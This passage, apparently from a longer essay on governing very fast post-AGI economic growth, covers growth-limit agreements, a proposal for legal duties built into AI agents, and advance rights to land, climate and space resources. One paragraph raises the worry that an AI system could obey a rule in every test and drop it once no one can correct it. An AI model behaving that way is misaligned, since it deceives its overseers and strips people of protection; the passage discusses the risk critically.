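In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman says that at the highest growth rates he considers, holding elections every four or five years would be like holding one election for the whole Industrial Revolution. He thinks even people who favor fast growth might accept an economy that doubles every year instead of every month.

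Shulman is reasonably hopeful that countries would avoid the very fastest growth, but he doubts they would restrict growth drastically. A place like the United Arab Emirates could become enormously rich by allowing growth that other countries forbid. He contrasts this with nuclear power, where a few permissive countries couldn't supply cheap electricity to everyone else. Fear of military rivals would be the strongest pressure to grow, so he thinks a significant slowdown would depend on the great powers finding a way to limit that fear.

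Suppose every country agreed to let its industry double only once in ten years, and a country with 1 percent of the world's industry broke the agreement and doubled every year. Its industry would match that of all the others combined in a little over seven years. That is long enough for the others to notice and stop selling it machinery, so Binder's warning that some country would always allow the robots is a little too pessimistic. But they would have to act within the first few years, while it still needed imports, and each would lose a profitable customer.

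### Duties built into AI systems

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers design AI agents to refuse orders to break important laws. Developers could add a duty to protect people's living conditions, so that an AI system managing a construction company would refuse to build on reserved farmland even if the company's owner insisted. This is the only proposal in this section that might still protect people after they had lost the power to punish anyone.

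The duty would have to name the particular farmland, river flows and temperatures to preserve. Otherwise, it could be met by keeping people alive in shelters. Specific limits would also be easier for outsiders to check.

The main objection is that developers can't yet be sure what their training produces. If Soares is right about that, an AI system might follow the rule in every test and then abandon it once nobody could correct the system. Hendrycks warns that competition could also favor less scrupulous systems. A duty to obey the law is also weak because whoever controls the legislature could repeal the protections.

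### Rights settled before growth begins

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists races to grab resources in space among the challenges governments should start preparing for now. The Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming territory there, but since 2015 American law has let companies own what they mine. Governments could instead agree in advance how much sunlight and material each country's people would own. A small precedent dates from 1988, when the International Telecommunication Union reserved at least one position in geostationary orbit for every member country, so that latecomers wouldn't find them all taken.

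On Earth, governments could give people permanent rights to farmland, water and a stable climate while these are still cheap to guarantee. Nobody yet knows who will own the largest automated industries, so many countries and companies might accept rules that would later cost those owners a great deal.

The Cherokee treaties also settled rights in advance, and they failed when a stronger party wanted the land. Rights settled early would protect people best if people also kept some means of enforcing them, such as control of chip supplies or ownership of power plants. Without those means, their rights would depend on AI systems keeping to their duties, or on rivals punishing one another for taking reserved land.
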